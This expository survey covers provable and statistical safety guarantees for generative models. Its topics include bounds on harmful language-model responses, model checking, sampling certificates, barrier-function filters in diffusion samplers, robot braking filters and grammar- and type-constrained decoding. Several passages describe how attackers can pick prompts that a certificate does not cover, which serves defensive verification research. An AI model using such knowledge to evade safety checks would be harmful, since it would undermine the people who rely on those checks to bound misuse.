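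When the reasoning chain for a toxicity prompt included a decision to refuse, the answer was certified risky in only 6 of 103 cases for one model and 9 of 301 for the other. Mismatches were more common on code. When the draft program in the chain passed the security rules, the answer was still certified risky in 11 of 49 cases for one model and 80 of 164 for the other.

In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft in the chain stopped before the line containing the weakness, and the models wrote that line only in their answers. Anyone reading only the chain would have missed the weakness, but the models had not settled on a secure version there either. These coding results therefore do not show that the models planned one thing and did another.

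The refusals also show why safety is hard to prove by enumeration. When a chain contained a decision to refuse, BEAVER certified the answer safe in 45 of 103 cases for one model and only 1 of 301 for the other. A refusal can be worded in many ways, and most of them had probabilities below the tolerance.

### Proving harm from below

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree, but only for harmful responses. The total probability of the harmful responses they find is a proved lower bound on the probability that the model gives a harmful response.

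The search uses a direction associated with harm, calculated as the difference between the model's average internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses. It favours partial responses that are both likely and aligned with this direction. A poor direction makes the search less productive but cannot make the bound false, because the oracle checks every response that counts towards the bound.

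One test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a dangerous request and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. An oracle classed a response as harmful if it contained any of three listed phrases. Random sampling found no harmful responses, which showed only that the probability of harm was at most 5.2%, with 95% confidence. The search proved that the probability was at least $4.25\times10^{-7}$. If the true probability were that low, random sampling would need about 2.4 million attempts on average to find one harmful response. In another test, the search found an unlikely token after which the model consistently gave a harmful answer.

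A lower bound on harm can show that a prompt is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' search and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, for two models. On the coding task, their version certified 12 prompts as risky for one model and 13 for the other, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. On the toxicity task, their version certified 6 and 20, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. But the comparison counted a prompt as risky only if unacceptable responses made up more than 10% of the response probability, whereas Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer failures.

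### Model checking of generated text

Model checking is an older branch of formal verification that explores the states a system can reach. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, applied it to language models by treating each partial text as a state and each token's probability as the probability of moving to the next state. PCTL, or probabilistic computation tree logic, adds probabilities to temporal logic. It can be used to ask how likely the text is to become biased at any point, or to stay readable after every token.

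At each step, the tool follows the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen share, or until it has followed a maximum number of tokens. It groups all other tokens into a single end state, which it doesn't explore further. In one test, it calculated how likely several models were to use male terms when continuing "The player won because". It followed at most 15 tokens per step, with a target share of 80%, for five steps. For Mistral-7B this produced about 255,000 states, which took more than six hours to build and another seven to check. The calculated probability that Mistral-7B would use male terms was 3.65%.

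Gross and colleagues present such answers as exact for the shortened process. For the original model, 3.65% is only a lower bound. If the tool keeps 80% of the probability at each of five steps, it covers $0.8^5$, or about a third, of the probability of the model's possible outputs. BEAVER accounts for the unexplored probability by adding it to its upper bound.

The probability lost to truncation grows quickly with text length. One readability test covered ten tokens, keeping at most three candidate tokens per step with a target of 60% of the probability. This can leave as little as $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%, of the total probability in the analysis. The reported 1.6% chance that one model's text stays readable throughout may therefore reflect the truncation more than the text.

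### Limits set by length and temperature

Longer responses are difficult for every method that enumerates them. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.8 to the most likely next token at every step. Its most likely 32-token response then has probability $0.8^{32}$, or about 0.0008, which is below the 0.001 tolerance used in BEAVER's coding and toxicity tests. At 320 tokens, the probability is about $10^{-31}$.

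This problem affects proofs of harm less than proofs of safety. If later tokens cannot undo a violation, a verifier can reject a response after a few tokens, while the probability of that beginning is still high. It usually has to reach the end of a response before accepting it. A length limit shortens the search, but the certificate then covers only tokens within that limit, so a 32-token certificate does not rule out a toxic remark at the fortieth token.

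Temperature and other sampling settings change the probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the coding and toxicity tests on Qwen3-4B under several settings. The table lists risky, safe and undecided prompts, as before.

| Sampling settings | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 103 / 53 / 144 | 52 / 144 / 104 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98 / 148 / 54 | 44 / 203 / 53 |
| Temperature 0.7, at most 20 tokens covering 80% | 102 / 189 / 9 | 45 / 234 / 21 |
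| Always the likeliest token | 85 / 215 / 0 | 31 / 269 / 0 |

Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on fewer responses, so BEAVER reaches a verdict on more prompts with fewer runs. It finds most of these additional prompts safe. A company that controls the sampling settings can therefore verify the model at the exact settings it deploys, with less computation. The certificate doesn't apply to other settings, which anyone who downloads the weights can choose.

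### Certificates from random samples

Sampling is practical for long responses because the time needed to draw and check one is proportional to its length, regardless of how many other responses are possible. It also works for models available only through a company's servers, whereas BEAVER needs token probabilities that such services may not provide.

The reasoning behind the Clopper–Pearson interval is simplest when every sample passes. If the true failure rate is $p$, then $n$ independent samples all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Rates that would make a clean result less than 5% likely can be ruled out with 95% confidence. The largest remaining rate is

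$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 samples contain no failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3 million samples with no failures. A two-sided 95% interval would take 3.7 million, because it splits the 5% allowance for error between its upper and lower bounds.

One failure in 300 samples raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%. Someone who sees that failure cannot draw another 300 samples and report only the batch without failures, because the calculation is valid only if the number of samples was fixed in advance and every result is counted. For the same reason, a developer who tests many versions of a model and releases the one with the best score needs new samples to certify it.

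### Certificates over many prompts

Most users will not type the exact prompts a developer has verified. A developer can make a certificate cover more prompts by drawing the ones to verify at random from a specified distribution. Wadhwa and colleagues combined this sampling with BEAVER, which proves the bounds for each sampled prompt, so only the choice of prompts is random.

Each task's distribution combines 32 to 50 basic requests with automatically generated instructions to misbehave. The 300 prompts in each task were a random sample from its distribution, so the number of risky ones gives a confidence interval for the proportion in the whole distribution. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy distribution are risky for every model tested. The corresponding lower bound ranges from 27% for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 46% for Llama-3.3-70B on code, and from 14% for Qwen3-4B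 to 90% for Gemma-3-12B on toxicity.

These are lower limits because BEAVER counts undecided prompts as not risky. The upper end of the interval bounds only the share of prompts that BEAVER would label risky, so the true share could be higher.

The distributions contain 10,000 privacy prompts, 4,096 coding prompts and 5,000 toxicity prompts, few enough to check them all instead of sampling. At the speeds Wadhwa and colleagues measured, BEAVER would take a little over an hour per model to check all the privacy prompts, and about six hours each for the coding and toxicity prompts. Real users' prompts are far too varied to check exhaustively.

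A certificate over a distribution of prompts describes an average, so it no longer applies when an adversary chooses the prompts. If one of 10,000 prompts always produces a harmful response and the rest never do, a prompt drawn at random causes harm 0.01% of the time, and 300 random tests will probably find nothing wrong. An attacker who discovers the bad prompt can use it every time. An attacker can also write a prompt outside the distribution, which the certificate does not cover.

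A certified failure rate still limits failures in use if the prompts differ only moderately from those tested. If the certified rate is $p$ and no prompt is more than $c$ times as common in use as in the tested distribution, the failure rate in use is at most $cp$. For example, if $p$ is 1% and $c$ is 3, the limit is 3%. But if an attacker always sends the same prompt, and it was one of 10,000 equally likely prompts in the tested distribution, $c$ is 10,000 and the limit is useless because it exceeds 100%.

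Statistical certificates for physical systems have the same weakness. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimate which states a system can reach, such as the positions a drone might occupy after five seconds. They train a diffusion model on simulated runs and use its error on a state to measure how unusual that state is. They then use separate runs to set a cutoff on this error, so that with 80% confidence the estimated set misses at most 0.1% of the states that occur.

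The largest system they tested was a simulated chemical reaction described by 8,192 numbers. They repeated the calibration 500 times, and the miss rate stayed within the limit 491 times. The guarantee does not depend on how well the diffusion model has learned. In a smaller test, a model trained on ten runs missed 0.08% of states, the same as one trained on a million, but its estimated set was far too large to be useful.

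The guarantee depends on the calibration runs being independent and drawing their starting states and inputs from the same distribution as the system in use. Someone who deliberately chooses the starting state or the inputs may be able to reach the missed states every time.

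## What does a safety filter inside a diffusion sampler guarantee?

A diffusion or flow sampler builds its output over many steps, so a program can intervene before the output is finished. A safety filter inside the sampler checks the unfinished sample at each step and, if necessary, moves it to try to bring the final sample into the safe set. The filter handles one sample at a time, so it does not have to bound the network's output for every latent input.

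Robot-control models can break limits that all their training examples respect, like the GAN route planners that learned only from good routes. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) describes a test that set a robot's position limits at the lowest and highest values in its training data. After training on that data, the model π0.5 stayed within the limits on 84% of steps when lifting a pot, but on only 20% when placing a shoe. For the same tasks, the figures for another model, Fast-WAM, were 15% and 6%.

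### Guidance, projection and barriers

Soft guidance adds a push at each sampling step, usually to lower a penalty or raise a classifier's score. The push may be too weak to overcome the network's own update, or it may move the sample somewhere worse. *ASAP* (Huang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) measured how far planned motions violated their constraints with and without guidance. Guidance cut the average violation from 0.31 to 0.11 for an arm stacking blocks, but raised it from 0.22 to 0.69 in a maze with new obstacles. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) notes that guidance makes safe routes more likely but does not enforce safety.

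Projection replaces a sample with the nearest point in the safe set. If a program finds that point exactly, the result is safe by construction. Finding the point is easy when the safe set is a box, because the program only has to clip each number to its range, but it is much harder when the set contains every motion that a robot arm can physically carry out among moving obstacles. Sayar and colleagues note that a solver may then fail to find any acceptable motion in the time allowed, especially if the diffusion model gives it a poor starting point. They use guidance to improve the starting point and leave the hard constraints to the solver.

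The remaining approach, from control engineering, uses a barrier function $h$ that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. The filter limits how far $h$ can fall in one step, for example to half its current value, so a sample that starts inside the safe set never leaves it.

A barrier function has to indicate which way to move a sample as well as whether it is safe. *CS-Pi* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm that must not touch a wine glass, where a yes-or-no test for contact has no useful gradient. An engineer can often solve this by using the distance to the glass instead. The gradient may also be unavailable because the robot's equations are unknown and there is only a simulator. For such cases, *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors* (Liu, Sun and Zhang, 2026) replaces the gradient with a search that tries many control sequences and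 penalises those that break the barrier condition.

### SafeDiffuser

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) brought barrier functions into diffusion sampling. At every denoising step, its planner solves a small optimisation problem to find the change closest to the model's own that meets a barrier condition at each point of the route.

Sampling starts from noise, so most points start outside the safe set and the filter has to bring them in. In the basic version, the violation shrinks exponentially. At a rate of 0.1 per step, 37% of it remains after 10 steps and less than a hundred-billionth after 256. It never quite reaches zero, so the proof requires enough steps.

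The basic version can also trap a route, because a point that starts in a safe place can never cross an unsafe one and may get stuck on the wrong side of an obstacle. Xiao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The "relaxed" version lets points break the condition early in sampling but enforces it by the end. The "time-varying" version starts with a larger region that contains the noise and shrinks it to the safe set.

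In the paper's maze test, the worst constraint value was −0.98 for the unfiltered planner and about $-2\times10^{-7}$ with the basic filter. The paper attributes the small remaining violation to computation error or the spacing of the steps. Each sampling step took about 15 times as long with the filter.

These results came from runs with many small steps. *PolyFlow* (2026) tested the three versions with only ten steps. With the basic version, 99% of samples were safe, compared with 14.5% for the relaxed version and none for the time-varying version.

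### A safe region that tightens around the sample

*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) also uses a region that tightens, and proves a theorem for finite-size steps with fresh noise. Its filter works with trained diffusion and flow models without modification.

Number the steps from $K$ down to 0, and let $\Delta t$ be the length of a step. Without the filter, the sampler would move from $x_k$ to

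$$\hat x_{k-1} = x_k + d_k + n_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the network's own move and $n_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise. For a flow model, $n_k$ is zero.

The starting noise $x_K$ almost certainly breaks the requirement, so the method adds an allowance $\varepsilon_k$ to the barrier function:

$$\tilde h_k = h(x_k) + \varepsilon_k.$$

The allowance starts large enough to make $\tilde h_K$ non-negative, never grows, and is exactly 0 at the end. The region where $h(x)+\varepsilon_k \ge 0$ therefore contains the noise at the start and coincides with the safe set at the finish. At each step, the next sample must satisfy

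$$\tilde h_{k-1} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha\,\Delta t)\,\tilde h_k, \qquad 0 < \alpha\,\Delta t \le 1.$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how fast the sample may approach the edge of the region. With $\alpha\,\Delta t = 0.1$, for example, $\tilde h$ can lose at most a tenth of its value in one step.

The safety proof is by induction. The choice of allowance makes $\tilde h_K \ge 0$. If $\tilde h_k \ge 0$ at some step, the condition bounds $\tilde h_{k-1}$ below by a non-negative number, so $\tilde h_{k-1} \ge 0$ too. At the last step the allowance is 0, so $h(x_0) = \tilde h_0 \ge 0$ and the final sample is in the safe set.

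This argument holds however accurate the network is and whatever the shape of the safe set. It does require the filter to act after the computer has drawn the noise $n_k$. Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so any correction chosen before the draw could turn out too small. A filter for a physical machine usually has to choose its correction before it can measure the disturbance, such as a gust of wind.

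To find the correction, the algorithm approximates $h$ by its tangent at $x_k$. If the allowance shrinks by the same amount at every step, the predicted value of $\tilde h$ after the unfiltered step is

$$p_k = \tilde h_k + \nabla h(x_k)\cdot(\hat x_{k-1}-x_k) - (\varepsilon_k-\varepsilon_{k-1}).$$

If $p_k$ is at least $(1-\alpha\,\Delta t)\,\tilde h_k$, the filter does nothing. Otherwise it makes the smallest correction that closes the gap:

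$$x_{k-1} = \hat x_{k-1} + \frac{(1-\alpha\,\Delta t)\,\tilde h_k - p_k}{\|\nabla h(x_k)\|^2}\;\nabla h(x_k).$$

This moves the sample in the direction that increases $h$ fastest. Small corrections should also keep the output close to what the model would have produced, and the paper bounds the resulting shift in the distribution.

### A run in one dimension

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall. Let $x$ be its distance from the wall in metres, so $h(x) = x-1$. The sampler starts from noise at $x=-2$ and takes four steps, during which the allowance falls from 4 to 0. Let $\alpha\,\Delta t = 0.5$, so $\tilde h$ can fall by at most half in one step. The network and the fresh noise together move the sample by +0.3, +1.3, +0.7 and +0.3. Without a filter, the sample would end at $x=0.6$, which is too close to the wall.

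| Step | Allowance | Unfiltered position | Lowest allowed | Correction | New position | $\tilde h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | – | – | – | −2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | −1.70 | −1.50 | 0.20 | −1.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.20 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, $\tilde h$ was 0.5 and had to stay at or above 0.25. Because no allowance was left, the position had to be at least 1.25. A position of 1 would have been safe, so the filter pushed the sample 0.25 metres farther than necessary. With $\alpha\,\Delta t = 1$, the same moves would have ended at exactly 1.

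Gadginmath and colleagues expect most of the correction to come early, while the sample is still mostly noise and changing it does little damage. This expectation depends on the model's own steps leading roughly towards the safe set. Here they led to an unsafe position, and the largest correction came at the end.

### Physics, bedrooms and a robot

Gadginmath and colleagues tested the filter on three diffusion models and report that every final sample met its constraint.

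The first model generated ten seconds of motion in the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions trace a butterfly shape and separate rapidly after tiny changes to the starting point. The constraint required the velocities implied by the path's 1,000 steps to match the equations with an average squared error of at most 0.001. The starting noise was so far off that it needed an allowance of about 16. The filter made most of its corrections in the first 40% of sampling. The filtered path stayed close to the true solution for the given starting point, whereas the unfiltered path had a convincing butterfly shape but did not follow that solution.

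The image experiment used a publicly available model that generates bedrooms at 256 by 256 pixels. A patch of 50 by 70 pixels had to match a picture of a window, apart from some blending at its edges. Each pixel had its own barrier function, which split the calculation into 3,500 small problems, each with three colour values. With 50 sampling steps instead of 200, the window was still correct but the rest of the room looked worse.

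They generated 500 such images with each of four schedules for shrinking the allowance. A standard diversity score for the area outside the patch ranged from 6.62 to 6.66, compared with 7.35 for the unfiltered model. They attribute the lower scores to every image having the same window, which limits the kinds of room that can surround it.

They also required the bottom third of a bedroom image to be dark and compared their barrier filter with projection at every step. Projection produced what looked like a strip of black tape across the picture, while the barrier filter produced dark furniture. This comparison is based on example pictures, without a measured score.

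The filter added about 13% to the time needed to generate a window image. The paper is inconsistent about the added time in absolute terms, giving about 33 milliseconds per image in the text but per sampling step in the table. The table is probably right. An increase of 33 milliseconds, or 13%, implies an unfiltered time of about 250 milliseconds, which is plausible for one pass through the network on the graphics card used but very short for the 200 passes needed for an image. If the table is right, the filter adds nearly seven seconds to each image.

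In the robot test, a diffusion model planned short sequences of positions for an arm pushing a T-shaped block. Jerky motion can damage motors, so the constraint limited the average squared change in direction and speed along each sequence. Over 100 episodes, the unfiltered model broke the limit an average of 14 times per episode. The filter removed all the violations and left the average reward at 0.92. Planning time rose 34%, from 47 to 63 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for a robot that updates its commands ten times a second.

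If all 2,000 window images passed, those results show with 95% confidence that the failure rate for the task is at most about 0.15%, and any stronger claim has to come from the theorem.

### The gap between the theorem and the algorithm

The theorem requires the exact barrier condition, but the algorithm enforces the tangent approximation. The two are the same in the wall example because $h$ is a straight line, but they can differ when $h$ curves.

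Suppose $x$ must lie between −1 and 1, and let $h(x) = 1-x^2$. The sample is at 1.5 with one step left, the allowance is 1.25, and the network would leave the sample where it is. Then $h = -1.25$ and $\tilde h = 0$, so the sample is on the edge of the current region. The slope of $h$ at 1.5 is −3, so the algorithm moves the sample left by $1.25/3$, or about 0.417, which would bring $h$ up to 0 if $h$ followed its tangent. The sample ends at 1.083, where $h$ is −0.17, so the output is unsafe even though the algorithm has met its condition.

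The error went in the unsafe direction because the tangent to this curve lies above it everywhere. The same is true of every function that subtracts a sum of squares from a tolerance, and the barrier functions in the image and robot experiments have that form. In the window test, the largest prediction error in a single step ranged from 5.8 to 22.7, depending on the schedule, against a tolerance of 0.005. The finished images still passed, and Gadginmath and colleagues attribute this to the slack in the barrier condition and a small extra allowance at the start.

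They do not prove that this slack is always enough. Their theory gives no bound on the accumulated error, which depends on the network. Without fresh noise, the error per step shrinks with the square of the step length, so doubling the number of steps should roughly halve the total error. With fresh noise, the error per step shrinks only in proportion to the step length, so doubling the number of steps can leave the total unchanged.

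If an error pushes the sample out of the region, making $\tilde h$ negative, the barrier condition only requires the violation to shrink by the fraction $\alpha\,\Delta t$ at each step. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 200 steps over one unit of time, that is 0.25% per step.

The remedy is to compute $h(x_0)$ for the finished sample and release the sample only if the value is non-negative. This check takes almost no time for the constraints in these experiments. It guarantees that every released sample satisfies the constraint, while the filter makes a sample likely to pass.

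Enforcing several constraints at once creates another gap, because there may be no single correction that satisfies them all. *PolyFlow* notes that such filters then need slack variables, which let the solver break a constraint in exchange for a penalty, and that these weaken the theoretical guarantee. Huang and colleagues tested a filter called SafeFlowMatcher on a hopping robot with a height limit. The filter still allowed violations of the limit, which they attribute to its slack variable.

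### Exact corrections from distances

Huang and colleagues remove the tangent error by using the signed distance to the edge of the safe set as their barrier function $h$, with positive values inside the set and negative values outside. From any point outside, $h$ rises by exactly one metre for each metre travelled towards the nearest safe point, so the tangent is exact along the correction's path.

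In the example with limits of −1 and 1, the signed distance is $1-|x|$. At $x = 1.5$ the distance is −0.5, so a correction of 0.5 moves the sample to 1. ASAP also takes the tangent at the position the sample would reach without the filter, instead of at its position before the step. The network's movement then adds no error, however large the step is.

The resulting theorem holds for any number of steps, even one. It requires the distance to be differentiable wherever the filter uses it. The distance is not differentiable at points equally far from two parts of the boundary, so the program has to choose one of the two directions there. If the distance is only an estimate but the engineer knows a limit on its error, a further result shows that adding a safety margin restores the guarantee.

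With one step, ASAP is the same as projecting the finished plan onto the safe set, so the last correction alone is enough to guarantee that the plan is safe. Earlier corrections matter for the plan's quality. Huang and colleagues tested this on the block-stacking arm with four sampling steps, and all three methods in the table were safe in every test.

| Method | Planning time | Task score |
|---|---|---|
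| Projection after the last step only | 0.05 s | 1.15 ± 0.79 |
| Projection after every step | 0.10 s | 1.45 ± 0.92 |
| ASAP, with a region that tightens | 0.10 s | 1.75 ± 0.83 |

The order fits the argument for a tightening region, but the scores vary so much between runs that the differences are weak evidence.

The gain in speed is much clearer, because ASAP uses a model trained to work in a few large steps. SafeDiffuser took 69 seconds to plan the same stacking task. For the maze, SafeDiffuser took 17 seconds and ASAP took 0.06. In a test with a real robot arm handing over an ice cream, SafeDiffuser took 13 seconds and ASAP took 0.04. Both kept every plan clear of the obstacle in all these tests.

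### When the barrier describes the wrong thing

Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, run the sampler on a compressed version of the picture and decode it at the end. Gadginmath and colleagues tried the window constraint on Stable Diffusion v1.5, whose decoder turns the sampler's 16,384 numbers into a picture with 786,432. They evaluated the barrier function on the decoded picture and worked backwards through the decoder to find the correction. A distinct patch appeared in the right place, but it was blurred and had the wrong colours.

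Gadginmath and colleagues conclude that in this setting the certificate carries over to the picture only up to the decoder's reconstruction error, and they suggest retraining the decoder or making a last correction to the pixels. Reconstruction error may not be the whole explanation. The barrier function was evaluated on the decoded picture, so a final value of zero or more would have meant that the picture passed. A failed patch therefore means that the filter did not meet its own condition. Perhaps no compressed input decodes to exactly that window, which would make the constraint impossible to satisfy. Or tangent predictions through the decoder may be poor, because a decoder is a strongly curved function. In either case, a check on the decoded picture would catch the failure.

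They also tried barrier functions built from image classifiers to keep out inappropriate content. Several attempts failed because the classifier gave unsafe pictures a high safety score, so the filter did not act. A final check with the same classifier would have passed those pictures too.

### Safety during sampling and safety on the road

A diffusion planner turns noise into a finished plan over sampling time, which is separate from the time over which the robot follows that plan. SafeDiffuser and ASAP apply their barrier conditions along sampling time. Ku and Lyu (2026) object in *PC-Diffuser* that this does not certify the motion a vehicle actually carries out.

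If the filter works, every point in the finished plan is a safe position, but a vehicle may be unable to follow those points. Suppose the filter shifts a point sideways by three metres to clear an obstacle, and the car is due there a tenth of a second after the previous point. Both positions are safe, but the car would have to travel sideways at 30 metres per second. Xiao and colleagues were aware of the difference between the two times, and left safety between points to a separate lower-level controller.

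One response is to apply the barrier condition to consecutive points of the plan. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025) does this during sampling, with a condition of the same form as before:

$$h(x^{\tau+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x^\tau),$$

where $\tau$ now counts the robot's own time steps. The method assumes that a model can work out which action leads from each state to the next, and that there are no limits on those actions. Real motors and steering do have limits, so the sideways jump remains possible. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (2026) proposes, as its title indicates, to bring the two kinds of time into line.

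Ku and Lyu instead put a simple model of the car's steering and speed inside the filter. At each denoising step, the filter simulates the car following the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished route. It keeps the simulated steering but slows the car wherever the barrier condition would otherwise fail. The slowed route then goes back into the sampler, so later steps can adapt to it. They call this approach path-consistent because the filter changes when the car reaches each place but hardly changes where it goes.

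The barrier function is the distance between two vehicles, treated as rods with a safety margin. With the steering fixed, the rate at which this distance changes is proportional to the car's speed $v$:

$$\dot h = c\,v.$$

If $c$ is negative, the car is approaching the other vehicle, and setting $v=0$ always satisfies the barrier condition. Ku and Lyu use this to prove that a safe speed always exists. But the formula leaves out the other vehicle's movement, and a real car cannot stop instantly. Their implementation also includes slack variables. The proof therefore falls well short of showing that the car will never collide.

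Ku and Lyu tested their method on 68 simulated traffic scenes in which the original planner always crashed. With their filter, the car crashed in 10% of them. The three versions of SafeDiffuser crashed in 79% to 89%. Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining crashes with their filter to simulated drivers who sometimes swarm around the car. On a broader set of scenes, the method raised the overall driving score from 0.83 to 0.88. Planning took five times as long as it did without a filter, which limited the car to two plans a second. Filtering only the finished route took 1.5 times as long as planning without a filter, and the crash rate was 17%.

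Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, leave the sampler unchanged and filter the motion of a robot arm that works close to people. A diffusion policy generates a short series of movements, and a planner turns it into a smooth path that the arm's motors can follow. A safety program then slows or stops the arm along that path.

Up to a thousand times a second, the program checks a plan in which the arm continues briefly and then brakes to a halt. It computes the regions that the arm and the person could each occupy during that time. If the regions do not meet, or if any contact would be gentle enough, the arm continues. Otherwise it carries out the last braking motion that passed the test. The proof is again by induction, but each step is now a moment of real time. The arm always has a verified way to stop, because it continues only after the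 program has verified a new one.

In three tasks with a real robot arm, the unfiltered policies were in an unsafe state 56% of the time, and every run had at least one violation. With the path-consistent braking filter, Römer and colleagues recorded no violations, and the average success rate was 80%, compared with 79% without it. They also tested a conventional barrier filter, which steers the arm away from people, on a task where a person and the robot sort blocks together. The robot completed the task in 43% of runs with the barrier filter, compared with 80% with path-consistent braking. The barrier filter often pushed the arm into positions that did not appear in the training data, and the policy recovered poorly from them.

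The guarantee holds only if the sensors' errors stay within known limits, the arm follows its path closely enough, and people move no faster than the program assumes. A purely digital filter does not need these physical assumptions. Braking cannot get the arm past an obstacle that stays in its way, and Römer and colleagues leave that case to future work.

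## What can be guaranteed while a language model is generating text?

A language model picks each token from a finite list, so a program can exclude the tokens that would break a rule. A safety filter inside a diffusion sampler instead has to move continuous values towards the safe set, often using an approximation. Excluding tokens gives an exact guarantee for rules about form, such as the grammar of a programming language. Rules about meaning are harder to enforce, and their guarantees are either statistical or depend on a proof that comes with the text.

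### From a grammar to a mask

Constrained decoding removes, before each draw, every token that would make an acceptable text impossible to finish. Let $L$ be the set of texts that a grammar accepts. A partial text $w$ is viable if some continuation $u$ completes it:

$$\text{viable}(w) \iff wu \in L \;\text{ for some } u.$$

A checker allows the token $v$ after $w$ only if $wv$ is viable. It allows the model to end the text only if $w$ is in $L$. The sampler sets the probabilities of disallowed tokens to 0 and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. Engineers call the list of allowed tokens a mask.

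Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, use the example of a grammar for sums with brackets, such as (1+2)+3. Suppose the model has written "(1" and assigns these invented probabilities to the next token:

| Next token | Text becomes | Can it be completed? | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| end of text | (1 | No, the bracket is open | 0.40 | 0 |
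| ) | (1) | Yes | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| )+ | (1)+ | Yes, as (1)+2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| + | (1+ | Yes, as (1+2) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| ( | (1( | No | 0.10 | 0 |

The guarantee follows by induction. The empty text is viable if the grammar accepts anything at all, each allowed token keeps the text viable, and the model can stop only at a text in $L$. Every text that ends normally therefore parses, regardless of the network's weights or the prompt. However, *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that masking distorts the relative probabilities of the acceptable texts.

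Computing the mask quickly is the difficult part, because tokens don't correspond one-to-one to the symbols of a grammar. The token ")+" covers two symbols, while "tru" is only part of the symbol "true". Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, and parsing the text afresh for each one would take seconds per step. Practical systems therefore do most of the computation in advance. GreatGramma, the algorithm that Bhat and colleagues studied, builds a table of the short symbol sequences that each token could produce from each state of the lexer, the component that groups characters into symbols. During generation, it only has to test those sequences against the parser's current state.

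### Unfinished texts, dead ends and bugs

The guarantee covers only texts that the model finishes. The grammar for sums lets a model keep adding "+1" forever, and if a length limit stops it at "(1+", the result does not parse. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) also notes that an exact mask does not guarantee that generation will end or that the program will do the right thing.

The mask must also never lead to a dead end, where the text is incomplete but no token is allowed. Suppose a grammar accepts only "1" and "(1)", and the vocabulary has no token for a closing bracket on its own. A checker that looks only at characters would allow "(" and then "1", after which no token could complete the text. Bhat and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every character is also a token, which is true of the common characters in most vocabularies.

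Finally, the checker has to be correct, and several have not been. Bhat and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which some published systems let invalid texts through, others masked valid tokens, and others never finished preparing simple grammars. They therefore proved GreatGramma's checker sound and complete, meaning it allows exactly the tokens that keep the text viable. The proof is written in Lean, so a computer can check it.

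The attempt revealed a bug in the published algorithm. One of their test patterns accepts "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on. The algorithm also let the text end after "ab", because reading "b" returned the lexer to its starting state, where the text was always allowed to end. Bhat and colleagues fixed this by adding a separate starting state.

Their theorem applies only to languages with a whitespace character that ends any symbol before it and has no meaning of its own. They proved that a simple version of JSON, a common format for structured data, meets this condition. Python and YAML may not, because indentation matters in both. One step of the verified program takes exponential time, because they wrote the program to make the proof clear rather than to run fast. The faster systems in everyday use therefore still lack a proof of this kind.

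### Types as well as syntax

Syntactically correct code often fails to compile. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) found that only 6% of the compilation errors in TypeScript programs written by language models were syntax errors. The other 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that requires a string.

In one example, the program so far ends with `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` requires a string. CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but doesn't compile. A checker that tracks types rejects this and allows `.toString()`, which converts the number to a string. The checker searches for a route to the required type in a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. Here, accessing `.toString` leads from "number" to "function that returns a string", and calling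 that function leads to "string". If the search finds no route, the checker rejects the token. The checker is sound, but it rejects some valid programs because types can nest without limit and the search cannot follow every route.

Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models on two sets of short programming tasks. Adding up their results for all six gives these numbers of programs that failed to compile:

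| Task set | Programs | No constraint | Ideal syntax check | Type check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 3,816 | 292 | 259 | 94 |
| MBPP | 2,304 | 248 | 233 | 117 |

The type check reduced the failure rate from 7.7% to 2.5% on HumanEval and from 10.8% to 5.1% on MBPP. These figures come from simulating a complete implementation. The real one covers only part of TypeScript, so the researchers kept every program that was generated without constraints and compiled, and regenerated only the failures.

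A sound method should leave no errors in finished programs. Some of the remaining failures were probably unfinished programs, because the experiment stopped generation after 300 seconds and kept whatever the model had written. Others may come from differences between the researchers' 11,000 lines of Python and the official compiler, which has more than 427,000 lines.

The median time per task rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, averaged over the models. The checker limits this increase by testing only the token that the model has drawn, and it has the model draw another only if that one fails. For the smallest model, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. Computing a full mask, which requires testing the whole vocabulary at every step, took much longer and exceeded a five-minute limit on every task.

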